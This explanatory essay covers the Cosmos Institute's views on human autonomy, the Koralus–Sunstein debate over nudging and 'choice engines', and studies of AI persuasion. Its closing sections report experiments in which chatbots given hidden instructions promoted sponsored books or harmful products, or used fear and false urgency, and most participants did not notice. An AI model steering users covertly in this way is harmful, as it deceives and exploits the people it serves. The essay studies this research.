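# The Cosmos Institute on protecting human autonomy from AI persuasion, nudging and paternalism

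## What is the Cosmos Institute, and what does it mean by human autonomy?

The Cosmos Institute is a US nonprofit that funds research, software prototypes and teaching to help people keep directing their own lives as they come to rely on artificial intelligence (AI). Brendan McCord founded it in 2024 and chairs it. According to *Unfinished Revolutions*, an events page from Oxford's Schwarzman Centre, he previously served as a submarine officer, built the US Defense Department's first applied AI organisation, and founded two AI companies that sold for a combined $400 million.

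The Cosmos Institute's launch post placed it between pessimists, who want to pause AI for fear of extinction, and accelerationists, who treat technology as an end in itself. McCord thought both had lost sight of what makes a human life go well. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* now lists three themes: human autonomy, truth-seeking (the ability to inquire openly and correct errors) and decentralization (systems that resist coercion, capture and control). The Institute says it has funded over 150 projects. Most of its money comes from individuals and foundations that share its commitment to "the principles of a free society", and McCord has contributed some of his own.

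The Institute gave founding support to the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) at Oxford and endowed a chair at the university, the McCord Professorship of Philosophy and AI. Philipp Koralus, a philosopher who studies human reasoning, is the chair's first holder and also directs the lab. The lab's task, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford launches Human-Centered AI Lab*, is to turn philosophical concepts into open-source software. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and one of the Institute's Founding Fellows, gave the annual Cosmos lecture at Oxford, titled "Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not", to an audience that HAI Lab (2026) put at more than 400. McCord draws on Koralus's work when he explains what good AI would do, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

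The small-grants programme began as Cosmos Ventures and is now Cosmos Grants. It copies the quick, light procedure of Emergent Ventures, run by the economist Tyler Cowen, another Founding Fellow. The Cosmos Institute's *Announcing Cosmos Grants* describes the first cohort, whose projects ranged from a computational theory of virtue ethics to a game in which players grow real organisms. The 2026 round had a track named "AI for Human Autonomy". It offered $1,000 to $10,000 or more for projects that applicants would build in 90 days. Applicants needed no credentials, and the institute promised them a decision in about four weeks. Applications closed on 26 July.

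The Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants are back!* explains the worry behind that track by contrasting AI with older tools. Writing let people store memories outside their heads, and the printing press spared them from copying texts by hand, but both left people to form their own judgments. AI tempts them to hand over deliberation as well. McCord's favourite illustration is a joke from late 2024 about "Claude Boys", teenagers who carry Anthropic's chatbot Claude everywhere and ask it what to do. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, hundreds of people online then adopted the role in earnest.

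### The basic terms

Autonomy means self-rule. Koralus uses the word more narrowly, for a person's ownership of their judgments about what is true and what to do. He uses "agency" to mean the ability to pursue one's goals effectively. A person can have a lot of agency but little autonomy if their AI gets them whatever they ask for but also determines what they ask for. Koralus argues that AI, as companies now build it, pushes people to give up either agency or autonomy, and that a different design could let them keep both.

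The other terms describe kinds of influence. A hypothetical bank that puts an AI adviser into its savings app can illustrate all of them.

Persuasion covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, such as the adviser laying out the case for a cheap index fund. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, often covertly. The adviser would be manipulating the customer if it waited until the market had fallen and the customer was frightened, then invented a deadline. A nudge changes how options appear without taking any away, as when the adviser lists one fund first with its box already ticked.

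Paternalism is steering or overriding a person's choice for that person's own supposed good. The ticked box is therefore paternalistic if the bank ticked it so that customers would retire with enough money, but not if it only wanted the fees. A bank that blocks a withdrawal "for your protection" is being paternalistic but isn't nudging, because it has removed an option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose defence of "libertarian paternalism" appears on the Cosmos Institute's *Reading List*, argue that defaults and wording inevitably influence people, so institutions may as well steer them towards their own welfare while leaving every option open.

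Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of giving them accurate information or good advice. For example, if a customer wants to put all their money into one stock, a sycophantic adviser tells them the plan is bold and thoughtful.

### Three statements of autonomy

The Institute has defined autonomy at least three times, and the definitions differ more than they first appear to.

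The 2024 launch post defines autonomy as the freedom to think and act independently, and divides it into external and internal freedom. External freedom is freedom from control. According to the post, top-down governance of AI threatens it, whether the motive is safety, a particular idea of fairness or love of power. Internal freedom is the freedom to develop and exercise one's capacities fully. The post argues that convenience threatens this freedom by eroding self-mastery, rational deliberation and courage, a list it takes from Aristotle. It also uses John Stuart Mill's defence of open argument to support the pillar then named "reason", and Alexis de Tocqueville's admiration for voluntary associations to support decentralization.

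In *Tool or Tyrant*, a talk at the site of Aristotle's school, the Lyceum, McCord describes autonomy as "the state of being free in one's mind and in one's actions". This has much the same two parts as the earlier definition, but here he argues for joining them. He takes from Aristotle the distinction between goods that people pursue for their own sake and goods that serve as tools. Thinking, making things and living among other people belong to the first group, and no machine can supply them, because they consist in a person doing them. Aristotle also wanted law to enforce a hierarchy of purposes. McCord disagrees, and credits free markets with the medicine, leisure and relief from drudgery that make a good life possible for so many.

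McCord argues that liberalism needs Aristotle because protecting people from coercion doesn't protect them from the dangers of comfort. In the nineteenth century, Tocqueville described this danger, known as "soft despotism", in which a power manages people's small affairs so gently that they gradually stop using their own will. McCord extends the idea from the state to algorithms that plant a preference and then satisfy it. He applies it even to the automatic toilet flusher, which he says removes a tiny act of virtue.

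The shortest of the three definitions is in the current FAQ, where autonomy is "the cultivated capacity for self-direction". The definition no longer includes freedom from control, and resistance to coercion is now part of decentralization. Autonomy in this sense is a capacity that a person builds through practice and can lose through disuse. The closest earlier view is that of Mill, who thought developing one's own character was worthwhile in itself. He wrote that a person whose desires are not their own "has no character, no more than a steam engine has a character" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*).

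Immanuel Kant comes in mainly through the Institute's seminars. In *Reflections from Aspen Institute's Socrates Seminar*, Kim reports that participants took from him the idea that people stay in a "self-imposed immaturity" because it is so convenient to let others think for them. This leaves out Kant's theory of autonomy, in which the autonomous will gives itself a law that any rational being could accept, and someone who merely follows their inclinations is not autonomous at all. If a woman gave up a legal career for pottery because she loved pottery, Kant would not credit her with autonomy for that reason, though the Institute might give her a good deal of credit.

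Someone has to interfere with a person to take away their freedom of action, but if autonomy is a capacity, it can weaken without any interference.

### Handing over the savings

Suppose a forty-year-old woman spends a month deciding whether to let an AI manage all her savings. She compares fees and past results, considers what else she could do with her evenings, and hands over all of it. She can cancel at any time. Ten years later she is richer than if she had managed the money herself, but she doesn't know what she owns.

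Many philosophers would readily call her autonomous. On the "procedural" accounts that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the majority view, a choice is autonomous if it has passed the person's own critical reflection, whatever the choice is, and hers has. She also keeps her external freedom, as the launch post uses the term. In Koralus's terms, she owns the judgment to delegate, but it is less clear that she owns the thousands of small judgments that follow from it. By the FAQ's definition, she has lost some autonomy, because at fifty she is less able to direct this part of her life than she was at forty.

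How much that matters depends on what she delegated. In McCord and Green's *From Philosophy to Code* (2025), a podcast interview with Caroline Green of Oxford, McCord says he doesn't much mind being a bad navigator, but he does mind people handing over deliberation about their ends. Choosing between two bond funds is like navigation. But managing all her savings also means deciding how much risk she can live with, whether she retires at sixty, and whether there is money to lend her brother when his business fails. An AI that optimises the account will make those decisions too, if only by default, and they are about what her money is for. She could keep those decisions and delegate only choices like the one between funds, and McCord's objection would then be much weaker.

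In *Ghost-Written Lives*, the philosopher Michael Garnett draws a finer distinction, between autonomy in choosing an arrangement (second-order) and autonomy within it (first-order). A volunteer soldier has second-order autonomy but gives up much of his first-order autonomy, and Garnett calls such people "autonomously nonautonomous". His main case is a wife who treats her husband's wishes as reasons in themselves, whatever they are. He argues that following an expert is different, because it means deferring to the expert's judgment and not the expert's will. Suppose a patient discovers that her doctor bears her a grudge and has prescribed medicine X to harm her, while privately judging Y to be best. If she wants to defer to the doctor's expertise, she should take Y.

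By that test the saver seems safe, because she follows the AI for its judgment about her interests. But Garnett's patient learns the truth by reading an open email on the doctor's screen. A saver whose adviser quietly favours the bank's own funds may never see such evidence, and will go on obeying the bank's will while believing she is trusting an expert's judgment. Garnett also leaves open which kinds of reliance on another's judgment, including an expert's, threaten autonomy, and the savings case raises that question.

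The capacity definition could also tempt designers into paternalism for the sake of autonomy. If self-direction is a skill, a designer might refuse, for the woman's own good, to manage her money until she had learned to do it herself. McCord has reason to resist this. In his conversation with Green, he accepts that free people will sometimes make tragic choices, and says that shielding them from all of these would take an unacceptable level of paternalism.

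### One value among others?

Many serious people do not rank autonomy first. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that the ideal of growing independence fits men's development better than women's, and the philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas put the claims of other people ahead of self-government. In a 2026 question-and-answer post from the Cosmos Institute, a reader named Turner Halle observed that China's AI strategy is also explicit and coherent but starts from different premises, and asked what makes the Institute's values more than "a well-packaged preference".

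McCord argues that a moral framework, whether Confucian, Christian or Marxist, has legitimate force over a person only if that person can genuinely endorse it. Endorsing it requires autonomy, the capacity to reflect on the framework and make it one's own. On this view, autonomy is a precondition of moral commitment rather than one value among many. Even a utilitarian, who would subordinate individual judgment to total welfare, must first judge that utilitarianism is right.

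The argument's weak point is its first step, that a framework binds only those who can endorse it. This is already a liberal claim, and some traditions deny it. McCord acknowledges this and gives the example of the Ash'ari school of Islamic theology, which holds that God's command makes an act right whether or not human reason would have agreed. He replies that freely choosing submission is quite different from never having had the choice. That is true, but an Ash'ari theologian could accept the difference and still hold that the command binds people in both cases.

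Even if the first step holds, endorsing a way of life takes only some minimum of reflection, far less than the lifelong exercise the Institute wants to protect. The woman with the savings was capable of that much reflection and spent a month on it. McCord's argument therefore supports her decision to delegate as strongly as it would support a decision to pick her own shares.

McCord anticipates the objection that this makes autonomy merely useful. He replies that the goods autonomy serves become moral goods for a person only when that person can adopt them as their own. This is convincing for a vocation or a political cause, but much less so for pain relief or a pension that lasts, which benefit even people who have never thought about them. McCord could say that these are not moral goods, but then his argument would not cover much of what an AI manager offers.

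Anyone who wants others to hold a view sincerely has a reason to leave them able to question it. An AI that shaped people's values so thoroughly that they could no longer question them would defeat that purpose for Confucians and Christians alike, so McCord's appeal to autonomy against such an AI is still more than a local preference.

A harder challenge comes from those who accept that people should be free to choose but ask what is so good about running one's own life. Mikhail Valdman raised it in "Outsourcing Self-Government" (*Ethics*, 2010). *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* raises a similar question with the case of a competent patient who faces a complicated operation. His physician understands both the risks and the patient's good better than he does. Why should he insist on deciding for himself if doing so would not make his life go better? Wall, in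 *Autonomy and Options*, holds that living autonomously benefits people whether or not they care about it, but he assumes this at the outset without arguing for it there. Others think it benefits only those who value it, in which case the saver who was glad to be rid of her portfolio has lost nothing.

McCord calls the arguments for outsourcing "formidable", and his best answer to them is in the 2025 interview rather than the 2026 reply. He draws on Adam Smith, who held that each person has to develop a conscience, an "impartial spectator" within. Where people have not done so, McCord argues, markets turn into cold calculation, and either opportunists exploit everyone else or officials must write rules for everything. He also argues that free government and science need people who can deliberate. If he is right, the saver's loss of practice also harms other people, so her consent alone cannot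 settle the matter. But one saver's ignorance of her bond funds would hardly threaten free government. His argument depends on the habit of outsourcing spreading from money to morals and from one person to millions, and whether that happens is an empirical question.

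## Why does Koralus think AI nudging threatens autonomy?

Koralus expects the habit of outsourcing to spread because people will have little choice about it. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (2025), he argues that modern life offers people more opportunities but makes them answer more questions before they can use any, and that AI will speed this up. Grants from the Cosmos Institute to Oxford supported the work.

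Someone who refuses AI help will face more decisions than they can think through, often while competing with people who accept it. They lose agency, and may eventually stop believing that their efforts matter much. Someone who accepts the help keeps their agency, but the system's recommendations and framing gradually set the priorities that determine where they end up. Koralus calls this "autocomplete for life", a phrase he borrows from McCord. He thinks that losing either agency or autonomy tends to weaken the other.

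Koralus studies government nudges to find out what would go wrong if we told an AI to improve people's lives while leaving them free to refuse. He argues that governments have already tried this apparent solution on a small scale through nudges.

His main example is the workplace pension. An employer enrols every new employee automatically and lets anyone leave by filling in a form. Nobody loses an option, and more people save. But some stay in only because they never read the form, and they must spend time on it to get their full choice back. The employer could instead make everyone answer the question. Neither answer would then take more effort than the other, but the wording can still matter, because asking people what they reject sometimes produces different totals from asking what they accept. Koralus calls a nudge that relies on wording alone a "pure nudge".

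### Are nudges inevitable?

In his 2016 book *The Ethics of Influence*, which Koralus quotes at length, Sunstein argues that some influence on people's choices is unavoidable. An employer can enrol people unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or require them to decide before continuing. The first two options steer people, while the third delays a new employee who wants to start work, and the order of the answers may still influence her choice. Sunstein therefore concludes that objecting to nudging in general is pointless. He thinks many nudges are defensible and some are obligatory, whether one cares most about welfare, autonomy or dignity. He rules out nudges with illicit ends, such as keeping a government in power, and says officials must be transparent and avoid manipulation.

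Koralus accepts those limits but points out that they weaken the theory. If a nudge can work, raise average welfare and still be wrong, then behavioural science alone cannot justify it, and each nudge needs a political justification like any other policy. He then disputes the claim that nudging is inevitable.

Koralus starts with evidence that many framings make no difference to what people choose. Researchers have had to work hard to find sizable framing effects, and some of these shrink with practice. For instance, people tend to overvalue what they already own, but experienced traders do this less. Koralus also notes that some researchers find no evidence that nudging works once they correct for publication bias. If a dozen wordings of the pension question produce the same result, an employer can pick any of them without nudging anyone. Koralus concedes that defaults are different, because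 nobody has enough attention to make an active choice about everything.

He also argues that unplanned settings differ in kind from designed ones. Sunstein counts a gust of wind and a romantic moon as choice architecture. Koralus compares this to calling the uncharted Amazon rainforest "garden architecture" and concluding that gardening is inevitable. The streets of many old cities developed without a planner, and the word "planning" means little if it covers them too.

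Finally, Sunstein doubts that there is a coherent difference between acting and failing to act. If there isn't, leaving a bad default in place is as much a nudge as designing one. Koralus answers that a government needs the distinction even if individuals don't, because a liberal government must leave people free to do many things that it may not do itself. For example, it must let churches recruit members but may not recruit for them.

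These replies answer the slogan that everything nudges, but they are much weaker against the example of the pension form. Somebody wrote the form, and an employer who knows that an opt-in version leaves some staff without a pension makes a decision by using it, so the comparison with an unplanned street no longer helps. An AI assistant is more like the form than the street, because a company trains it and each of its answers has to put something first. Koralus can still argue about which ends an assistant should serve, but he can't argue that it could do without choice architecture. He reaches a suitably modest conclusion, that a policy called a nudge still has to be justified by the usual arguments.

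### What a good default can cost

Koralus's more original objection concerns learning. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher of science Karl Popper for the idea that many people acting separately can find and correct errors that no central authority would catch. He calls this decentralized adaptive learning, and his two main examples are markets and science. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises and people drink less coffee, though few of them have heard about the frost. In science, researchers mostly choose their own questions and criticise one another's answers, and no agency decides what is true.

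Koralus thinks the ability to adapt matters more than what it has produced so far: "The seed corn counts for more than the harvest." He connects this to Mill's contrast between living truths and dead dogma. A civilisation that only taught from inherited textbooks might have correct beliefs, but Koralus doubts they would still count as knowledge, because they would rest on ancient authority.

A default can therefore be right today and still do harm. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension based on their final salary, and it required almost no decisions from them. Taking what they were given was a sensible habit, but it became dangerous when employers and governments changed the system. Koralus suspects that the old pensions had helped to cause this problem by letting people stop thinking about long-term planning, and that automatic enrolment, the new default,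 could do the same again even though it looks like a reasonable repair.

Koralus gives examples of how default pensions might go wrong. They usually put money into index funds, which buy a broad slice of the stock market at low cost. If enough money goes into these funds, markets could become less stable or the economy less innovative. Or privately owned AI companies could take over much of the economy, and funds that hold only publicly listed firms would miss the gains. He presents these as illustrations, not predictions. He worries that an employee who has never thought about her investments would be poorly placed to respond.

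Koralus offers no evidence that automatic enrolment makes people worse at planning. The closest evidence comes from a study of nine US firms that introduced automatic saving between 2005 and 2011. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The earlier employees raised their own contributions over time and closed much of the gap, which fits Koralus's argument because people left to decide for themselves did adapt. But employees given a default also made their own decisions. Across 21 plans that raised contributions automatically unless the employee objected, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, and 29% accepted the third. Neither result measures anyone's ability to plan, though the second makes it harder to believe that a default stops people from using their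 judgment.

Markets and science are also a problematic model because they improve through many trials, most of which fail and leave someone worse off. A person retires only once, so if she learns at sixty-five that she should have saved, it is too late for her to act on the lesson, though it may help her younger colleagues.

### What AI adds

Sunstein turned to AI partly because ordinary nudges are crude. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) proposes "choice engines", AI systems that learn about a person and recommend what to choose. His longer *Brave New World?* (2024) explains why personal tailoring matters. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks affect people without self-control problems more than people with them, and the average person in one large sample would pay about $1 not to see them. Automatic enrolment might likewise do nothing for employees who would have joined anyway,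 while hurting some who would be better off not enrolled but never get round to opting out. A choice engine could try to work out what suits a particular person, such as a cautious fifty-year-old with two children and a salary of $150,000.

Koralus first asks whose agent such an engine would be. A health agency may confront people with gruesome labels, but he doubts that anyone would buy an assistant that did so. He infers that personalised versions of many existing nudges make sense only if somebody other than the user controls the AI. This inference is hasty, because people already pay for apps that lock them out of social media. In *Second-Order Agency*, Sunstein (2024) also observes that many people value deciding when to decide, and may gladly hand a burdensome choice to a doctor or an algorithm, as the saver who delegated her portfolio did. Still, Sunstein envisages engines that the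 law might authorise or even require, and Koralus has reason to worry about central control of those.

Koralus also objects that the public cannot scrutinise nudges that differ from person to person. If a firm puts all its employees into the same pension, they can discuss it and a union or newspaper can attack the policy, but if each employee sees a different default, they have no shared experience to complain about. Koralus mentions Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy notorious for tailoring messages to voters' psychological profiles. He thinks a general notice that an assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be about as useful as a cookie banner. This objection applies by Sunstein's own standards, since he requires nudges to be transparent.

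A regulator could recover some of that transparency by running thousands of fictional employee profiles through the engine and publishing where it steered each one, which it could hardly do with human advisers. But specialists would then be doing the scrutiny, and Koralus wants citizens to be able to notice and argue about what is happening to them.

AI would also remove any limit on the scope of nudging. An employee sees the pension form once in each job, while an assistant could frame her choices about what to read, whom to meet and which jobs to apply for. Koralus adds that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. An assistant involved in most of those decisions could shape the standards by which its user judges everything else, including whether to keep using it.

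His last objection is again about learning. Any nudge assumes a model of how the world works and what different actions lead to. If millions of people see their options through one such model, they have fewer chances to find out that it is mistaken. For example, if an assistant rates index funds so highly that it never mentions anything else, few users will try the alternatives, and few will be in a position to notice if conditions change. Koralus would not be reassured if the system could revise its own model and values, because he thinks that would give up democratic control as well. He also expects outsiders to exploit any shared set of criteria, as agencies already do when they sell companies a better chance of appearing in ChatGPT's answers.

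Koralus calls the result "soft totalitarianism". That is a strong term for a set of defaults, but the worry about a single model is serious because the harm could occur without bad motives or even bad advice. It would depend on most people using the same system or very similar ones. A dozen competing assistants with different views about pensions would leave plenty of room for error and correction.

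### Sunstein's liberal AI

Much of this would not surprise Sunstein, who imagines engines that enrol workers in plans with high fees or serve the provider at the worker's expense, and wants legal safeguards against them. He also allows for different degrees of steering. A mild engine might only offer a menu, a moderately paternalistic one might show an "are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks before selling an expensive plan, and a highly paternalistic one might forbid the plan. Users could choose between a simple version and one that gives them all the information, and could see cars ranked with or without the cost of pollution. An engine that showed the options it rejected would partly answer the objection about filtered learning.

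In his newer defence, *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein cites Mill and Hayek in support of his position. Both valued freedom of choice largely because of what individuals know about their own lives, and Sunstein argues that a well-designed engine can respect that freedom while supplying missing information and correcting biases. He also warns that illiberal AI already exists.

The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that this leaves out part of what Mill and Hayek argued. Mill also valued choosing because it exercises judgment, and Hayek thought people create local knowledge by acting and living with the results, so nobody can collect it beforehand. Koralus fears that the engine will keep giving an answer that is no longer right, while the Institute fears that people will stop practising how to find answers themselves, even if the engine keeps giving the right one.

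The Institute also asks who decides what counts as a bias. Sunstein wants engines to counter "present bias", the tendency to neglect one's future welfare. He admits this assumes that a person at thirty and the same person at seventy are one self whose welfare should be added together, and he openly accepts that assumption. An engine that pushes an employee to save more applies the assumption to her, whether or not she shares it. She may prefer to spend on her children now and live modestly later, which could be a bias or a view about how to live. The engine has to treat it as one or the other, and if she trusts the engine, she may never learn that this was open to question.

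### Do ordinary nudges work?

Koralus argues that nudges aren't inevitable, citing research that found no evidence that they work. He also warns that nudging with AI could undermine self-rule. This is awkward, because if nudges don't work, it is hard to see why nudging with AI would be a threat.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications and found that nudges shifted behaviour by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. But journals prefer to publish successes. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this, and the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The estimated effect of nudges that supply information fell to zero. The estimate for the category that includes defaults was 0.12, but its range ran from 0 to 0.43, so the data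 settled little about the kind of nudge that matters most to Koralus. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely, and acknowledged that some nudges might work.

Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to averaging the effects at all. The largest food effect in the collection, more than three standard deviations, came from a study in which a cafeteria served 50% larger portions of pasta and people ate more of it. Barbara Rolls, who ran the study, told them it involved no nudging. Simmons and his colleagues think defaults obviously have large effects, whatever the average is.

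Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also objects that the corrections assume true effects spread evenly on both sides of the average. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that almost half of all nudges backfire, although 91% of the observed results were positive. In the same models, the positive effects alone average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the method, so some nudges probably work. But an employer can't use that average to predict whether a new nudge will work, because it excludes the failures.

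DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, largely avoided the problem of missing failures by obtaining every trial that two large US nudge units had run. The full sample covered 126 trials and 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals, and they attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication. A more recent synthesis of meta-analyses, listed in New Economics Papers (2025), also finds a small positive average effect of 0.063 after correction.

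Pensions show that a strong nudge can have a weak long-run effect. Automatic enrolment greatly increases the number of employees who contribute. But Choi and colleagues also accounted for employees who caught up without the nudge, and for job changes and the money people withdrew when they left. Across nine firms, automatic policies raised long-run saving by an average of 0.6% of income, compared with the 2.6% that older methods would have suggested.

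Koralus can consistently argue that clever wording seldom changes people's decisions but defaults often do, and that AI will create many more defaults. He should then worry less about how an assistant phrases its advice than about what it does by default and what it leaves out. Small effects could also add up. If an assistant framed a thousand of someone's decisions in a year and shifted the probability of each choice by 1.4 percentage points, about fourteen would come out differently. Tailoring nudges to each person might have a larger effect, but only if AI can predict which nudge will work on whom, and studies of ordinary nudges cannot settle whether it can.

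Dung (2025) argues in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* that a weak nudge is not proportionately less objectionable. A hidden nudge that fails is no more transparent than one that works. This supports Koralus's complaint about public scrutiny but not the one about learning, since a nudge that changes nobody's choices doesn't stop anyone from learning.

The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that a nudge's effect depends on whether it points to something the person already wanted, not on whether anyone has told them about the nudge. That is reassuring for a pension form, but less so for an AI assistant that has helped shape its user's wants for years.

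## Does AI in fact steer what people believe and choose?

Suppose the woman with the savings asks an AI assistant about gold and then wants to buy some. The assistant has changed her belief. It may have given her good reasons, or it may have bypassed her reasoning, for instance by criticizing every alternative because a gold dealer was paying for the recommendation. If she consults it about every investment for ten years, she may become worse at judging investments herself, even if every answer was honest.

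Each of these claims needs different evidence. Researchers can measure a change in belief by asking people what they think before and after a conversation, and most experiments on AI persuasion measure only this. To show that an AI bypassed someone's reasoning, they must also look at how it persuaded them. To show that people's capacity to judge has declined, they would have to test people without the AI after long use.

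### Persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's side than those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the chat's effect remained a month later.

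The researchers also told the models to use different strategies, such as storytelling or appeals to moral values. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best and was 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. But it also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up became less accurate but no more convincing.

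Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared newer models with skilled humans in a study of 6,923 people. The human persuaders included four world-champion debaters and a group of professional fundraisers. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Practising against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

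AI also affected what people did with real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser.

Both studies measured changes in belief, and it is unclear whether the AI bypassed anyone's reasoning. Giving people facts and evidence is normally a way to persuade them without manipulation. But few people could check 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, and participants seemed largely unable to tell the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why more claims persuade better: each claim might add some weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about, or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. In the last case people would hardly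 be weighing the arguments, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

The effects also faded: the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Participants were paid volunteers who exchanged text messages with a stranger. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day might be persuaded repeatedly or learn to discount what it says.

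Persuasion of this kind can also help people. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, describes the effect as durable and large compared with earlier attempts, though Costello's study didn't test whether a human could have done as well. A model that answers a believer's own arguments with evidence may well leave them better able to think about the subject. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, also led by Costello, which found that language models can talk people into conspiracy theories too.

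### How much does tailoring add?

Much of the fear about AI influence is that a system that knows someone's age, politics and anxieties will tailor an argument that works on them. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), by Francesco Salvi's team, seemed to support this. In its experiment, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans, which would raise a 50% chance to just under 65%. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

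The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues had more than ninety times as many participants and compared tailored AI directly with untailored AI. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, whether the researchers put information about the participant into the prompt or trained the model to use it. The debate result is much less precise, since the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. Its headline figure also compares a tailored AI with a human, so it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of using AI. The larger study is better evidence that tailoring adds little to a political argument.

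But the only personal information it tested was people's starting opinions, their written reasons for them, and nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that has managed someone's money and messages for years knows much more about them, and neither experiment shows how far it could use that knowledge to steer them. Koralus's complaint about public scrutiny applies whether or not the nudges work, so weak tailoring doesn't answer it.

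### Steering with a hidden aim

Participants in the political studies could usually see which side their partner was on, but a shopper may not know that a chatbot is promoting particular products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 US ebook readers each choose a book from an online catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine put sponsored books at the top of its results, 22.4% of participants chose one, about the share expected by chance. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did.

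Only 22% of the people in that last group noticed any bias. Warning participants and labelling the books "Sponsored" lowered the share who chose a sponsored book to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. A chatbot told to hide its aim led fewer people to choose a sponsored book (40.7%), but only about 15% of its users noticed any bias.

Research on ordinary nudges suggested that wording matters less than defaults. In this experiment, the chatbot's descriptions affected choices far more than the order of the books, which made little difference. An assistant writes the description of every option and can adjust it to what the user has just said. The chatbot praised the sponsored books, but how it described the other books better predicted its success. Participants chose sponsored books more often when it attached more caveats to the others or described them more flatly. They also chose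 them more often when it related a sponsored book to their own tastes, so tailoring may matter more in shopping than in politics. But the chatbots chose these tactics themselves, so the tactics may not have caused the result.

This study gets closer to showing that an AI bypassed people's reasoning, because participants compared rigged descriptions and most didn't know it. Still, they didn't clearly regret their choices. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. Customers would have more to regret if a bank's assistant steered them towards the funds with the highest fees.

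Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an AI assistant could steer people towards harmful choices. Their 233 participants rated four options in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, then discussed them with GPT-4o and rated them again. In some groups, GPT-4o had secret instructions to promote a harmful option, such as a cheap tracker with an expensive subscription. In the shopping scenarios, participants in these groups switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time, compared with 28% with a neutral assistant (the paper's abstract gives 36%). In the emotional scenarios, they switched about 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics didn't increase the switching. Most participants still found the manipulative assistants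 helpful. The choices were hypothetical and the products invented, so participants risked nothing by taking bad advice and had no brands or friends' opinions to weigh against it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from how often people changed their minds. Of the 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, some discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards that argued for one side. The researchers always gave Gemini a hidden goal. In one version they told it to use tactics such as appeals to fear and false urgency, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies in the first version contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8%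 in the second. The two versions changed people's minds about equally often, and both were more persuasive than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion.

A company could therefore remove such tactics from its assistant and still have one that was very good at pushing its products. The study is limited, since an AI judge counted the tactics, and only in the policy conversations. A threatening sentence also shows that the model tried to manipulate the reader, who may have seen through it. The AI had its strongest effects on investment choices and its weakest on health, where one version did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

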